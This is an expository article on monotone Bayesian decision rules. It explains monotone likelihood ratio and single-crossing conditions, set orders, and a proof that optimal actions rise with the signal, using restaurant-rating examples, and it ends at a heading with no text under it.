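# When the Best Action Rises with a Private Signal: Monotone and Ordinal Choice in Bayesian Decision Problems

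## What is the decision problem, and what does it mean for a choice to rise with a signal?

In a Bayesian decision problem, the decision maker starts with probabilities for the possible facts, revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. In many problems, the facts, evidence and actions can all be ordered from low to high. For example, a lender uses a credit score to set a borrowing limit, and a doctor uses a blood test to set a dose. We expect a higher reading to lead to a higher action, or at least never a lower one. Choice with this property is called monotone.

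This intuitive pattern does not follow from Bayes' rule alone, and much work in statistics and economics has sought conditions that guarantee it. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, developed the statistical theory for evidence that can be summarised by a single number. In economics, Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of an optimisation problem to move in one direction as a parameter, such as a private signal, increases.

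### States, signals, actions and costs

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, describe a setting that contains all the parts. A customer eats at a restaurant, forms a noisy private impression of the food, and posts a rating online. The quality of the restaurant is the state, written x, which takes one of the values 1, 2, ..., X from worst to best. The customer does not know x. She has a prior π(x), the probability she gave each quality before the meal, and a signal y, her impression. A table B(x,y) connects the two: it holds the chance of signal y when the state is x, so the entries for any one state add up to 1. She then picks an action a from the ordered list 1, 2, ..., A and bears the cost c(x,a). (A payoff is a negative cost, so a reader who prefers to maximise loses nothing.)

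A decision rule assigns an action to every possible signal. Lehmann (1959) set up statistics in these terms in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*. He thought the cost function was perhaps the hardest part of a problem to specify, and he doubted that anyone in practice usually knows the prior. The set-up here takes both as known, but his doubts are a reason to value results that hold for every prior, or for a wide class of costs, above results for one particular prior or cost function.

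After signal y, Bayes' rule gives the revised (posterior) probability of state x:

P(x | y) = B(x,y) π(x) / σ(y), where σ(y) = Σₓ B(x,y) π(x).

The normalising constant σ(y) is the overall chance of seeing y, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The expected cost of action a is therefore

Σₓ c(x,a) P(x | y) = [ Σₓ c(x,a) B(x,y) π(x) ] / σ(y).

Now σ(y) depends on the signal and not on the action. Once the signal is in hand, every action's expected cost has the same positive number underneath it, and removing that number cannot change which action is cheapest. The rule becomes:

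choose the a that minimises W(a,y) = Σₓ c(x,a) B(x,y) π(x).

We call W(a,y) the weighted cost of action a at signal y. Weighted costs at different signals can't be compared as expected costs, because W(a,y) omits σ(y), which varies with the signal. At a single signal, however, the difference W(a+1,y) − W(a,y) has the same sign as the difference in true expected cost, and that sign is enough to choose between the two actions.

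Planning ahead leads to the same rule. Suppose the decision maker must commit to a complete rule before any signal arrives and wants the lowest average loss over all states and signals. That average is a sum with one term for each signal, which is the weighted loss from the action the rule assigns to that signal. The action chosen at one signal doesn't affect the other terms, so she can minimise each term separately. Lehmann set this equivalence as an exercise.

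### A restaurant and three reports

A restaurant is poor, fair or good (states 1, 2 and 3), each with prior probability 1/3. The decision maker hears three reports, which are independent given the state. Each is favourable with probability 0.2 if the restaurant is poor, 0.5 if it is fair and 0.8 if it is good. Her signal is the number of favourable reports, from 0 to 3. She gives a rating a of 1, 2 or 3, and her loss is (x − a)², where x is the state, so she loses 1 if the rating is one step off and 4 if it is two steps off.

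The signal probabilities come from the binomial formula. One favourable report from a poor restaurant, for instance, has probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384. Since the prior is the same for all three states, it multiplies every weighted cost by 1/3 and can go the way of σ(y). With one favourable report the sums are then:

- Rating 1: 0 × 0.384 + 1 × 0.375 + 4 × 0.096 = 0.759
- Rating 2: 1 × 0.384 + 0 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.096 = 0.480
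- Rating 3: 4 × 0.384 + 1 × 0.375 + 0 × 0.096 = 1.911

Rating 2 wins. The same arithmetic fills in the other rows.

| Favourable reports | B if poor | B if fair | B if good | Sum for rating 1 | Sum for rating 2 | Sum for rating 3 | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.157 | 0.520 | 2.173 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.096 | 0.759 | 0.480 | 1.911 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 0.384 | 1.911 | 0.480 | 0.759 | 2 |
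| 3 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 2.173 | 0.520 | 0.157 | 3 |

The best ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3. In the second row, after one favourable report, the best rating is 2 even though the most likely state is "poor", with posterior probability 0.384/0.855 = 0.449 against 0.439 for "fair". This is because the restaurant still has an 11 per cent chance of being good, and calling a good restaurant poor incurs a loss of 4.

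The answer can be checked a second way. Lehmann's exercise also covers squared error, for which the decision maker's best choice would be the posterior mean of the state if she could name any number. The means after 0, 1, 2 and 3 favourable reports are 1.22, 1.66, 2.34 and 2.78. Expected squared error equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance of the rating from the mean, so when only whole ratings are available she chooses the nearest one, which again gives 1, 2, 2, 3. The average squared error of this rule is 1.274/3, or about 0.42, compared with 0.67 for rating every restaurant 2, which is the best she could do without the reports.

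### Monotone rules and their cutpoints

A decision rule is monotone if a higher signal never leads to a lower action, meaning that the action at y′ is at least as high as the action at y whenever y′ > y. The action can stay the same, as it does between one and two favourable reports. Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, calls the problem itself monotone only if a higher signal brings a higher optimal action.

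Monotone rules are few and easy to describe. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign three ratings to four signals, but only 15 never fall, because a rule that never falls can rise at most A − 1 times when there are A actions. In *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, Athey (2001) relied heavily on this fact to study auctions and similar games, where each player acts on private information. With finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a step function, so listing the points at which it jumps describes it completely.

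Those points are the cutpoints. The restaurant rule has two, because the rating moves from 1 to 2 at one favourable report and from 2 to 3 at three. The assignment 1, 1, 3, 3 skips the middle rating and has only one cutpoint, at two favourable reports, while a rule that always gives a 2 has none. With only two actions, the rule is a single threshold. Karlin and Rubin describe the statistician in this case as taking the first action below some value and the second above it, and perhaps having to randomise exactly at that value. A decision maker with a prior does not need to randomise, because if two actions tie for the lowest expected loss, any mixture of them has the same expected loss.

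### When several actions tie

The set of best actions at signal y, M(y), can contain more than one action, because actions can tie for the lowest weighted cost. We therefore have to define what it means for a set to rise with the signal.

Economists usually compare sets of actions using the strong set order, which Amir and Rietzke (2025) define for very general action sets in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*. For an ordered list of actions, M(y′) is at least as high as M(y) if, for every action a in M(y) and every action b in M(y′), the lower of the two belongs to M(y) and the higher belongs to M(y′). When each set contains one action, this is the ordinary comparison of two numbers.

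It follows that the lowest minimiser rises with the signal. Let y′ > y, and let a and b be the lowest members of M(y) and M(y′). If b were below a, the strong set order would put b in M(y), contradicting the choice of a as its lowest member. The same argument in reverse shows that the highest minimiser rises too, so a decision maker who always breaks ties downward, or always upward, follows a monotone rule.

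If a decision maker breaks ties haphazardly, her choice may not rise with the signal. If actions 1 and 2 tie at two neighbouring signals, she could take 2 at the lower signal and 1 at the higher. Athey points out that such a dip can occur only where both actions are optimal at both signals, so it does not lower her expected payoff, and an equally good monotone choice always exists. Ruling out dips altogether requires a stricter relation, which Amir and Rietzke call "completely lower": every optimal action at the lower signal is at or below every optimal action at the higher one.

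The converse of the result about lowest and highest minimisers fails. Suppose actions 1 and 3 tie at the lower signal, and actions 2 and 3 tie at the higher. The lowest minimiser goes from 1 to 2 and the highest stays at 3, so neither falls. But the strong order fails, because comparing 3 from the first set with 2 from the second requires 2 to belong to the first set, and it does not. If neither the lowest nor the highest minimiser falls, the weak set order of Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, still holds. It requires each member of the lower set to have something at least as high in the upper set, and each member of the upper set to have something at least as low in the lower one. On an ordered list, the strong order adds only the requirement that an action from one set that lies between two members of the other must belong to the other as well. Che and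 colleagues argue that dropping this requirement loses little of substance, since it treats the two sets alike and does not indicate which is higher. That seems right for someone who always breaks ties upward or always downward.

### Rising beliefs and rising actions

In the restaurant example, the beliefs rise along with the ratings. As the number of favourable reports increases from 0 to 3, the posterior probability that the restaurant is better than poor rises from 0.21 to 0.55, 0.89 and 0.99, and the probability that it is good rises from 0.01 to 0.11, 0.45 and 0.79. For every threshold, each belief gives at least as much probability to exceeding it as the previous belief does. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and Lehmann calls a quantity whose distribution dominates another's "stochastically larger". It leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked. For example, being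 certain that a restaurant is fair gives more probability to "better than poor" than believing it is equally likely to be poor or good, but less to "good", so neither belief dominates the other.

The best action can fall as the signal rises, even when beliefs rise with the signal. Suppose a guidebook editor hears the same three reports and can either leave the restaurant alone (action 1) or send a reviewer (action 2). A visit is worthwhile only if the restaurant is fair, because poor and good restaurants are easy to judge without one. A needless visit carries a loss of 1, and missing a fair restaurant carries a loss of 2. With no favourable reports, the weighted losses are 2 × 0.125 = 0.250 for leaving it alone and 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.520 for a visit, so she leaves it alone. With one favourable report they are 0.750 and 0.480, so she sends a reviewer. The table is symmetric, so she also sends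 one after two favourable reports but not after three. Her best actions for zero to three favourable reports are therefore 1, 2, 2, 1. This rule is Bayesian and uses the same evidence as before, but the action falls between two and three favourable reports.

Whether the rule rises depends on both the signal and the costs. The standard condition on the signal is a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that for any two states, the chance of the signal under the higher state divided by its chance under the lower one never falls as the signal rises. The standard condition on costs is single crossing, which means that as the state improves, the extra cost of a higher action over a lower one changes sign at most once, from positive to negative. The editor's costs violate single crossing because a visit costs her more than staying away when the restaurant is poor, less when it is fair, and more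 again when it is good.

We can also ask how much of the result depends on the sizes of the losses and how much only on their order. In the ratings example, the best ratings were 1, 2, 2, 3 when the loss from a two-step error was 4. If that loss is 50, the decision maker gives 2 whatever signal she hears, because an extreme rating risks a two-step error. If it is 1.05, a two-step error is barely worse than a one-step error, and the best ratings become 1, 1, 3, 3. All three loss schedules rank the errors the same way, with the smallest loss for an exact rating and the largest for a two-step error. The cutpoints differ across the three schedules, but the best rating never falls as the signal rises.

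After the costs are averaged over the states, applying any strictly increasing function to the three weighted costs in a row of the table cannot change the chosen rating, because the smallest cost stays the smallest. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles are referring to this operation when they call a rising best action an ordinal property. Stretching the costs before averaging is a much stronger test, and one example in which the rule kept rising does not show that it always will.

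## What must the signal be like for a higher reading to be better news?

In the restaurant example, each extra favourable report moves the decision maker's beliefs upward because of the signal probabilities in the table. With a different table, a higher reading can make the better states less likely. The usual way to rule this out is to require a monotone likelihood ratio (MLR), the condition on which Karlin and Rubin built their theory of monotone decision rules.

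### The condition and how to check it

For a state x and a higher state x′, the likelihood ratio at signal y is B(x′,y)/B(x,y), and MLR requires that this ratio never fall as y rises, whichever two states we compare. In the restaurant example the ratios are:

| Favourable reports | Fair against poor | Good against fair | Good against poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.256 | 0.25 |
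| 2 | 3.906 | 1.024 | 4 |
| 3 | 15.625 | 4.096 | 64 |

The ratios in every column rise with the number of favourable reports. The odds of a favourable report are 1 to 4 at a poor restaurant, 1 to 1 at a fair one and 4 to 1 at a good one, so each extra favourable report multiplies the first two ratios by 4 and the last by 16.

Multiplying out the fractions gives a version that also works when some probabilities are zero. For x′ > x and y′ > y,

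B(x′,y) B(x,y′) ≤ B(x,y) B(x′,y′).

For a table of probabilities this property has the name total positivity of order 2, or TP2. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2018), in *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing*, state it for neighbouring rows and columns only:

B(x+1,y) B(x,y+1) ≤ B(x,y) B(x+1,y+1).

For poor and fair restaurants and zero and one favourable reports, the left side is 0.125 × 0.384 = 0.048 and the right side is 0.512 × 0.375 = 0.192, so the inequality holds. When every entry is positive, checking neighbours is enough. The ratio for two distant states is the product of the ratios for the neighbouring states between them, and if none of those positive ratios falls as the signal rises, their product doesn't fall either.

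This shortcut can fail when the table contains zeros. Suppose a poor restaurant gives signal 1 or 2 with equal chance, a fair one always gives signal 3, and a good one gives signal 1 or 3 with equal chance. Every neighbouring pair of rows and columns passes the test, yet the ratio of good to poor falls from 1 at signal 1 to 0 at signal 2, because a good restaurant never gives signal 2. So when the table has zeros, we have to check every pair of states and every pair of signals.

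### From the signal to the belief

Dividing Bayes' rule for one state by Bayes' rule for another removes σ(y), the overall chance of the signal:

P(x′ | y) / P(x | y) = [ π(x′) / π(x) ] × [ B(x′,y) / B(x,y) ].

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds do not depend on the signal y, so under MLR the posterior odds of any higher state against any lower one never fall as y rises. By definition, the belief after a higher signal is therefore higher in the likelihood ratio order.

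First-order stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of exceeding each threshold, follows by addition. Fix a threshold t and split the states into those above t and those at or below it. Let H(y) be the sum of B(x,y)π(x) over the states above, and L(y) the same sum over the states at or below. Now take the TP2 inequality for each pair with x′ above the threshold and x at or below it, multiply both sides by π(x)π(x′), and add up over all such pairs. The sums factor, leaving

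H(y) L(y′) ≤ L(y) H(y′).

So the odds of exceeding the threshold, H/L, are at least as high at y′ as at y. The probability of exceeding it, H/(H + L), rises with the odds, so it is also at least as high at y′. This holds for every threshold t, so the belief at y′ dominates the belief at y. In the restaurant example, the odds of "better than poor" are 0.471/0.384 = 1.23 after one favourable report and 0.759/0.096 = 7.91 after two, which correspond to the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.89 found earlier.

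The likelihood ratio order is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose a guidebook recommends a poor restaurant with probability 0.1, a fair one with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.5, perhaps because some good restaurants are too expensive for its readers. A reader with equal priors who finds no recommendation gives the three states probabilities of 0.50, 0.22 and 0.28. A reader who finds a recommendation gives them 0.08, 0.50 and 0.42. The second belief dominates the first because it gives more probability to "better than poor" and to "good". But the odds of good against fair fall from 1.25 to 0.83, so the second belief is not higher in the likelihood ratio order.

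This matters as soon as the reader learns that the restaurant is not poor. She then believes it is good with probability 0.56 if the guidebook left it out and 0.45 if the guidebook recommended it, so the recommendation is now bad news. The likelihood ratio order rules out such reversals. As *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes, one belief is above another in this order exactly when it dominates the other after both are conditioned on any subset of the states.

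### Better news for every prior

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one signal "more favorable" than another if it leads to a strictly dominating posterior for every prior that leaves some doubt about the state. He proved that this happens exactly when, for every pair of states, the likelihood ratio of the higher state to the lower is strictly greater at the first signal. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the version with weak inequalities, in which a higher signal gives a dominating posterior for every prior if and only if the likelihood ratio never falls as the signal rises. This version matches MLR as defined here.

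Adding over pairs of states works for any prior, so it proves that MLR is sufficient. To prove that MLR is also necessary, we only need priors that put probability 1/2 on each of two states. Under such a prior, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio of the two states, and dominance means a higher probability of the better state. So if a higher signal is to be at least as good news, the likelihood ratio of the better state to the worse one cannot fall as the signal rises. Repeating the argument for every pair of states gives MLR.

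This is why no weaker condition on the signal works for every prior. Any table that violates MLR does so for some pair of states, and if a decision maker is sure that the truth is one of those two, some higher signal will be worse news. The failure can also occur with a less extreme prior. A reader who gives probability 0.1 to "poor" and 0.45 to each of the other states believes the restaurant is good with probability 0.455 without the guidebook's recommendation and 0.446 with it. The same table did not cause this failure with equal priors, so a weaker condition may be enough when we know the decision maker's prior.

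Milgrom also distinguished good news from news that is better than some other news. A signal is neutral if it leaves every prior unchanged, which happens when its probability is the same in every state. It is good news if its probability rises with the state, and bad news if its probability falls. One favourable report out of three has probability 0.384 at a poor restaurant, 0.375 at a fair one and 0.096 at a good one, so it is bad news, though better news than no favourable reports. Two favourable reports have probabilities of 0.096, 0.375 and 0.384 at the same restaurants, so they are good news.

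### Larger signals that are worse news

It might seem enough for better states to produce larger signals, in the sense that the distribution of the signal in a higher state dominates its distribution in a lower one. MLR implies this, as Lehmann showed, but the converse fails, and the gap can upset the decision. Consider two states and three signals:

| Signal | Chance in the low state | Chance in the high state | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of the high state from equal priors |
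|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

Signal 2 is stronger evidence for the high state than signal 3, even though the high state tends to produce larger signals and the signal and the state are positively correlated. The chance of exceeding signal 1 is 0.9 in the high state and 0.5 in the low state, and the chance of exceeding signal 2 is 0.5 in the high state and 0.4 in the low state. Signal 2 therefore has probability 0.4 in the high state and 0.1 in the low state, which makes it four times as likely in the high state. Signal 3 has probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, so it is only 1.25 times as likely.

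Suppose the decision maker must act low or high. Acting high in the low state costs 2, acting low in the high state costs 1, and a correct action costs nothing. With equal priors, acting high is worthwhile only if the reading is more than twice as likely in the high state as in the low state. If the signal has three readings and only the middle one meets this condition, her best actions from the lowest reading to the highest are low, high, low. The costs are regular, since each action is best in its own state, so the fall from high to low is due to the signal alone.

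Her best rule has an expected cost of 0.40. Among the rules that never fall as the signal rises, the best is to act low at every signal, which has an expected cost of 0.50, so a monotone rule would do no better than ignoring the signal. If the two mistakes had equal costs, the cutoff for the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her best actions would be low, high, high. When MLR is violated, the best action can fall as the signal rises, but whether it does depends on the cost function.

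### What relabelling can repair

In this example, the best action falls from signal 2 to signal 3 only because of how the signals are labeled. Swapping those two labels doesn't change the evidence or the best response to each piece of it, but the likelihood ratios are then 0.2, 1.25 and 4 in order, and the best actions are low, low and high.

The same repair works for any table with two states. There is only one pair of states, so each signal has a single likelihood ratio, and we can list the signals in the order of that ratio. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, can therefore say that any experiment with two states satisfies MLR. With two states, the condition doesn't restrict how the evidence arises or how informative it is. It only requires that the order we already had in mind, such as the order of test scores, match the order of the likelihood ratios. That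 requirement can still be important, because a bank that lends by credit score cares whether a higher score is better news about the borrower.

With three or more states, MLR also restricts the evidence itself, because the same order of signals has to work for every pair of states. Kartik and colleagues give an example of a signal with two values that reveals only whether the middle state is true. The first value always occurs in the middle state, and the second always occurs in the lowest and highest states. The first value is therefore better news when the choice is between the lowest and middle states, but the second is better news when it is between the middle and highest. Neither order of the values works for both pairs, so the signal violates MLR however its values are labelled.

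Milgrom showed that signals of any form, such as geological reports or satellite photographs, can be replaced without loss by a single number with strict MLR exactly when every two of them are comparable. Two signals are comparable if one is more favourable than the other or if they lead to the same posterior from every prior. The number can be the posterior mean of any increasing function of the state, computed from any prior that gives weight to more than one state. In the restaurant example, the posterior mean of the state would work as well as the number of favourable reports. If some signals are not comparable, the order of the posterior means may change with the prior, as happened with the guidebook's recommendation.

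### Families that satisfy the condition

For many standard distributions nobody needs to check a table. Lehmann treated a large group of them together, the one-parameter exponential families, in which the chance (or density) of signal y in state x has the form

C(x) h(y) exp[ Q(x) T(y) ].

Dividing the expression for x′ by the one for x cancels h(y), so the ratio depends on the signal only through exp{[Q(x′) − Q(x)] T(y)}. If Q rises with the state, the ratio rises with T(y), and the decision maker should use T(y) as her signal. For the binomial distribution, T is the number of successes and Q is the logarithm of the odds of success. For Poisson counts, Q is the logarithm of the mean, and for a normal reading with known variance, Q is the mean divided by the variance.

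If Q falls as the state rises, higher readings are worse news. Suppose the decision maker keeps asking for reports until she has heard three favourable ones, and her signal is the number of unfavourable reports she hears before then. Q is then the logarithm of the chance of an unfavourable report, which is lower at better restaurants. MLR holds again if we put a minus sign in front of the count, so that fewer unfavourable reports make a higher reading.

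The variance of a normal reading must also be the same in every state. Let the reading have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the low state, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the high state. A reading of 0 favours the low state, with a likelihood ratio of high to low of 0.44. But a very low reading is overwhelming evidence for the high state. A reading of −5 has a ratio of about 1,500, because it is unusual in the high state but almost impossible in the low one.

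Outside the exponential families, there is a simple test for signals that equal the state plus independent noise. Lehmann proved that such a signal has MLR exactly when the logarithm of the noise density is concave. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log g(y − x′) − log g(y − x),

where g is the noise density. It compares the height of log g at two points that are always x′ − x apart. Raising y slides both points to the right, and the difference never falls, for any pair of states, exactly when the slope of log g never increases. Normal, logistic, exponential and uniform noise all pass. So does double exponential noise, with density proportional to e^(−|u|), although there the evidence reaches a ceiling. With states 0 and 1, the ratio climbs from 0.37 at a reading of 0 to 2.72 at a reading of 1 and is flat on either side, so a reading of 50 is no better news than a reading of 1. It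 is no worse either.

### Heavy tails and faulty instruments

Cauchy noise has a bell-shaped density, proportional to 1/(1 + u²), with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. A higher state still shifts the whole distribution of the reading upward. But the likelihood ratio of state 1 to state 0 at a reading y is (1 + y²)/(1 + (y − 1)²), which rises to about 2.62 at y = 1.62 and then falls back towards 1. It is 1.23 at a reading of 10 and 1.02 at 100. A reading of 100 means an error of 100 in state 0 or 99 in state 1, and these are nearly equally likely, so the decision maker learns almost nothing about the state.

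With the earlier costs, acting high requires a likelihood ratio above 2, which occurs only for readings between 1 and 3, so as the reading rises she acts low, then high, then low again. If states 0 and 1 were the only possibilities, she could relabel the readings by their likelihood ratios so that a higher label was always better news. This doesn't work if state 2 is also possible, because a reading of 1.62 is better evidence than 2.62 for state 1 over state 0 but worse evidence for state 2 over state 1.

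MLR fails when the unknown state is the centre of a Cauchy distribution. Lehmann pointed out that it does hold when the state is the distribution's spread around zero and the signal is the absolute value of the reading. A reading far from zero is then good evidence that the spread is large.

Even noise with bounded errors can fail the test if it mixes small errors with occasional large ones. Suppose a parcel weighs 1, 2 or 3 kilograms, with equal prior probabilities. The scale's error is usually uniformly distributed between −0.25 and 0.25 kilograms, but one time in ten the scale malfunctions and the error is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 kilograms. A reading of 3.1 makes a weight of 3 kilograms about 99 per cent probable. A reading of 4 can only come from a malfunction and leaves the three weights equally likely, so the lower reading is better news.

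By Milgrom's theorem, if strict MLR fails, there is some prior for which a higher signal does not lead to a dominating belief. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, show that for any prior that is bounded and leaves some doubt, there is additive noise under which the belief after a lower signal dominates the belief after a higher one. This noise is symmetric and has a mean of zero, and larger errors are never more likely than smaller ones. Assuming that errors are unbiased, symmetric and usually small is therefore not enough to make higher readings better news.

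Because of such reversals, a stricter standard can select worse papers on average. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* presents an example by Lagziel and Lehrer in which a journal editor relies on a referee who grades a paper correctly with probability 0.8 and is otherwise two grades too high or too low, with equal chance. If the editor publishes the 5 per cent of papers with the highest reports, their average quality is close to a B+. If she publishes the top 13 per cent, the average rises to an A−. Excellent papers are so rare here that most of the highest reports go to overrated ones. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, combined this example with the result of Chambers and Healy to obtain a stronger version, in which the whole distribution of quality is better under the lower standard.

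Milgrom found a similar effect in pay. Suppose a firm's profit is a worker's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A profit of 1 must come entirely from luck, so the worker made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 means an effort of 0.1. An owner who wants to reward effort can therefore sensibly pay less when profit is 1 than when it is 0.1.

### Several signals at once

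A decision maker often has several readings that do not reduce to one number. The condition that takes the place of MLR is affiliation, which Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, used to study bidders with related information about an object's value. Let z and z′ be two lists of values for the state and all the signals, and let f be their joint probability or density. Form one new list, z ∨ z′, from the larger value in each position, and another, z ∧ z′, from the smaller. The variables are affiliated if, for all z and z′,

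f(z ∨ z′) f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) f(z′).

Affiliation means, roughly, that high values of some variables make high values of the others more likely. With one state and one signal, substituting z = (x′,y) and z′ = (x,y′) into the affiliation inequality gives the TP2 inequality, so affiliation is then the same condition as MLR.

Affiliation is easy to establish when the signals are independent given the state. Milgrom and Weber showed that the state and the signals are then affiliated if each signal has MLR on its own. The three restaurant reports are an example. They also proved that, under affiliation, the expected value of any nondecreasing function of the variables never falls when one signal rises and the others stay fixed. Applied to a function that is 1 when the state exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, this result implies that the belief after a higher signal first-order dominates the belief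 after a lower one, as before.

When signals share a source of error, MLR for each one separately is not enough to make a higher reading of each better news. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has an exercise in which one signal is the state plus a bias plus noise, and a second is the bias plus separate noise, with all components normal and independent. For example, the first could be a critic's rating of a restaurant, and the second a measure of how generous that critic usually is. On its own, a higher rating is good news about the restaurant, and the measure of generosity is neutral. But once the rating is fixed, a higher measure of generosity is bad news, because more of the rating is then likely to be due to generosity.

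Affiliation also implies that belief rises when every signal is at least as high as before, but it doesn't determine what happens when one signal rises and another falls. If one critic is more reliable than another, for example, the prior can determine whether praise from the first and criticism from the second is better news than the reverse. Milgrom and Weber therefore treat summarising each bidder's information in a single number as a substantive assumption, and they note that such a number is generally difficult to derive from several separate pieces of information.

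## What must the costs be like, and why does the best action then rise?

MLR makes beliefs rise with the signal, but the best action can still fall, as the guidebook editor's case showed. To rule out such cases, we also need a condition on the costs.

### The extra cost of a higher action

Take a lower action a and a higher action b, and let d(x) = c(x,b) − c(x,a) be the extra cost of the higher one in state x. The costs satisfy single crossing if, for every such pair of actions and any two states x < x′,

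- d(x) ≤ 0 implies d(x′) ≤ 0, and
- d(x) < 0 implies d(x′) < 0.

If the higher action costs no more than the lower one in some state, it costs no more in every higher state, and if it costs strictly less, it still costs strictly less in every higher state. As the state rises, the extra cost of the higher action can therefore go from positive to zero to negative, but its sign never changes in the other direction. The definition in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) has the same two parts, with the inequalities reversed because it uses payoffs instead of costs.

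Costs are submodular if d(x) never increases as the state rises. For neighbouring states and actions this means

c(x+1,a+1) − c(x+1,a) ≤ c(x,a+1) − c(x,a).

Submodular costs always satisfy single crossing because d(x′) is no larger than d(x). So if d(x) ≤ 0, then d(x′) ≤ 0, and if d(x) < 0, then d(x′) < 0.

Squared error is submodular. The extra cost of rating b over rating a is

(x − b)² − (x − a)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2x),

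which falls steadily as x rises and changes sign halfway between the two ratings. For ratings 1 and 2 it is +1 at a poor restaurant, −1 at a fair one and −3 at a good one. The same holds for any loss that is a convex function of the error x − a, such as the absolute error, or a lopsided loss that punishes overrating three times as heavily as underrating. A convex function rises faster, or falls more slowly, the further right we go, and this makes the extra cost of the higher rating fall as the state improves.

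Single crossing allows more. In the ratings example, let a one-step error cost 1 and vary the cost of a two-step error:

| Cost of a two-step error | Extra cost of 2 over 1 (poor, fair, good) | Extra cost of 3 over 2 | Extra cost of 3 over 1 | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1, −1, −3 | +3, +1, −1 | +4, 0, −4 | Submodular |
| 1.05 | +1, −1, −0.05 | +0.05, +1, −1 | +1.05, 0, −1.05 | Single crossing only |
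| 0.5 | +1, −1, +0.5 | −0.5, +1, −1 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | Neither |

When a two-step error costs 1.05, rating a good restaurant 2 is only slightly better than rating it 1, so the advantage of the higher rating shrinks from 1 for a fair restaurant to 0.05 for a good one. The advantage stays positive, which is all that single crossing requires.

To check that costs are submodular, it is enough to compare neighbouring actions. The extra cost of moving up several actions is the sum of the extra costs of the single steps, and if none of these increases with the state, neither does their sum. To check single crossing, we have to compare every pair. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 2 and 0 in the low state, and 0, 3 and 1 in the high state. Action 2 costs more than action 1 in both states, and action 3 costs less than action 2 in both states, so both neighbouring pairs satisfy single crossing. But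 action 3 costs 1 less than action 1 in the low state and 1 more in the high state, so the pair 1 and 3 violates it. Even a decision maker who knows the state then chooses action 3 in the low state and action 1 in the high state, so the best action falls as the state rises.

### The proof

The central result is that if the signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLR) and the costs satisfy single crossing, the set of best actions rises with the signal, whatever the prior.

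Fix a lower action a and a higher action b. The difference between their weighted costs at signal y is

D(y) = W(b,y) − W(a,y) = Σₓ d(x) B(x,y) π(x),

and it has the same sign as the expected extra cost of b. Now take a higher signal y′, suppose for the moment that every entry of the table B is positive, and let

R(x) = B(x,y′) / B(x,y)

be the likelihood of the higher signal divided by that of the lower one. Dividing the TP2 inequality by the two likelihoods of the lower signal shows that R(x) never falls as the state rises.

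Let x₀ be the lowest state in which d(x) ≤ 0. If there is no such state, the higher action costs more in every state and is never worthwhile, so there is nothing to prove. Otherwise,

d(x) [R(x) − R(x₀)] ≤ 0 for every state x.

Below x₀, the extra cost is positive and R(x) is at most R(x₀). At x₀ and above, the extra cost is zero or negative and R(x) is at least R(x₀). The product is therefore at most zero in both ranges.

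We can rewrite this inequality as d(x)R(x) ≤ R(x₀)d(x). Multiply both sides by B(x,y)π(x), add up over the states, and use R(x)B(x,y) = B(x,y′). The result is

D(y′) ≤ R(x₀) D(y).

The extra weighted cost of the higher action at the higher signal y′ is therefore at most R(x₀) times its extra weighted cost at the lower signal y. Since R(x₀) is positive, a higher action that was worthwhile at y is still worthwhile at y′, and one that was strictly better at y is still strictly better at y′.

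We can check the inequality with the restaurant numbers. We compare ratings 1 and 2 under squared error as the number of favourable reports goes from one to two. The likelihood ratios R are 0.25, 1 and 4, and the extra cost first turns negative at "fair", where R is 1. If we leave out the common prior of 1/3, the extra weighted cost after one favourable report is 0.480 − 0.759 = −0.279. The inequality bounds it above by −0.279 after two reports, and its actual value is 0.480 − 1.911 = −1.431.

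The result for pairs extends to the whole list of actions. Let a be a best action at y and b a best action at y′. If b is at least as high as a, the strong set order holds for this pair automatically. Suppose instead that b is lower than a. Then a is at least as good as b at y, so it is also at least as good as b at y′. Since b is best at y′, a must be a best action there too. If a were strictly better than b at y, it would also be strictly better at y′, which is impossible because b is best there. So b is also a best action at y, as the strong set order requires. The lowest and highest best actions therefore both rise with the signal.

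### When some likelihoods are zero

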